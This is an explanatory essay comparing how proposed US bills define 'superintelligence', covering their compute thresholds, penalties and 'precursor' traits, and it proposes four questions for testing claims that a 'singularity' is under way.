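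Lawmakers who want to regulate smarter-than-human machines have chosen the word "superintelligence", and they have had to define it. In the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (2025) proposed a government programme to test advanced AI. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from early September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to outlaw superintelligence. They introduced the bill later that month, and its wording had changed, judging by Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

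| Text | How the system compares with humans | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Matches or exceeds them across most domains or tasks | It must also work autonomously for long stretches, and be potentially able to change itself in ways that could escape human control |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | Matches or exceeds them across a broad range of domains or tasks | None, but a system able to disempower humanity counts as well |
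| Sanders and Casar's bill, as Stan describes it | Exceeds them in most domains or tasks | None, but a system able to destroy or disempower humanity counts as well |

A machine that exactly equalled a typical adult at every task would be superintelligent under the summary but not under the bill. It would also pass Hawley and Blumenthal's comparison with humans, although most people would call it AGI. Neither Hawley and Blumenthal nor the summary specifies whether "human" performance means that of an average adult or the best expert. The choice could shift the date when a machine counts as superintelligent by years. It could also decide whether somebody goes to prison, since violating Sanders and Casar's bill could bring a sentence of up to 20 years.

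The clause about disempowering humanity covers a danger that the comparison with humans would not. A system that could design and release a devastating virus might be worse than people at almost everything else. But regulators can't test for this ability by letting a system try, so they would have to infer it from safer experiments.

Both bills also set thresholds based on the number of operations used to train a model, which developers can check in advance. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers who refuse to take part would pay at least $1 million a day. Their bill uses "artificial superintelligence" mainly to tell the government what to study and prepare for, so the term's vagueness does little harm. Sanders and Casar would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new federal department had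 written rules.

A precise threshold can still be in the wrong place. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier. Hawley and Blumenthal's programme would not have covered those models. Their bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass that definition into law before it took effect.

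Sanders and Casar also try to prevent superintelligence by banning systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes one of them, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The article argues that this already describes leading models, and that the sponsors admitted as much when they announced that today's AI "can automate research to build smarter AI". Whether it does depends on what "automate" covers. OpenAI's agents complete many research tasks without help, but no known system runs the whole process. Roll Call lists another trait, the capacity to deceive humans, which read literally would include a poker program that bluffs.

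Researchers can work with a rough definition and improve it later, but a developer who might go to prison needs to know before training a model whether it will be legal. Even the narrow definition would not be enough for that. Lawmakers would have to add a list of abilities, a pass mark for each and someone to run the tests. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements that ban superintelligence. Those would need even more care, because inspectors from rival countries would have to reach the same verdict on the same machine.

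### Four questions for any claim about the singularity

Whatever people decide about the word, they can ask anyone who uses it four questions:

1. What quantity has changed, or will change?
2. What threshold must it pass?
3. What is the cause?
4. What would show that the claim is false?

Altman's remark in July 2026 that we are "in the singularity" answers none of them. His listeners could complete it in several ways:

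| Quantity | Threshold | Cause | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general intellectual ability of a single mind | Above that of the most capable humans | Somebody has built or become such a mind | A broad test on which some people outscore every existing system |
| The pace of AI progress | Twice the earlier pace | AI does much of the research | A return to the old pace, or proof that extra staff and chips explain the rise |
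| World economic output | Doubles within a year | Machines have taken over production and research | Ordinary growth figures |
| The accuracy of forecasts | No better than guessing | Minds greater than ours shape events | Forecasters who keep doing better than chance |

The thresholds in the second and third rows are arbitrary, and others might prefer a tripling of the pace or an economy that doubles in a month. But the thresholds are explicit, so people can see what they are disagreeing about.

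Whether a singularity seems to be under way can depend on what is measured. Axios points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside AI laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life, because companies have to reorganise their work and people have to learn when to trust the systems. A researcher who measures what models can do and an economist who measures output could therefore give opposite answers in the same month and both be right.

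People who use the word broadly tend to skip the question about the cause, but the answer can also determine whether a claim is true. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast as they used to, which is close enough to the threshold in the second row. The claim is roughly true of one company if AI caused most of that increase, but false if most of it came from additional computers that Anthropic would have bought anyway.

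The last question is the hardest one for Altman. In July he said humanity was in the singularity, and in December he said it was on the eve of it, but he has not described anything that could have happened in between to prove either statement wrong. He added in July that he had been waiting for this his whole life. The July statement about the singularity needs no threshold if it only describes how the year felt to him. To make a claim about the world, he could have said something like "AI has doubled the pace at which our models improve, mostly by doing research that people used to do." That claim doesn't need the word "singularity", and OpenAI's own records could show whether it is true.
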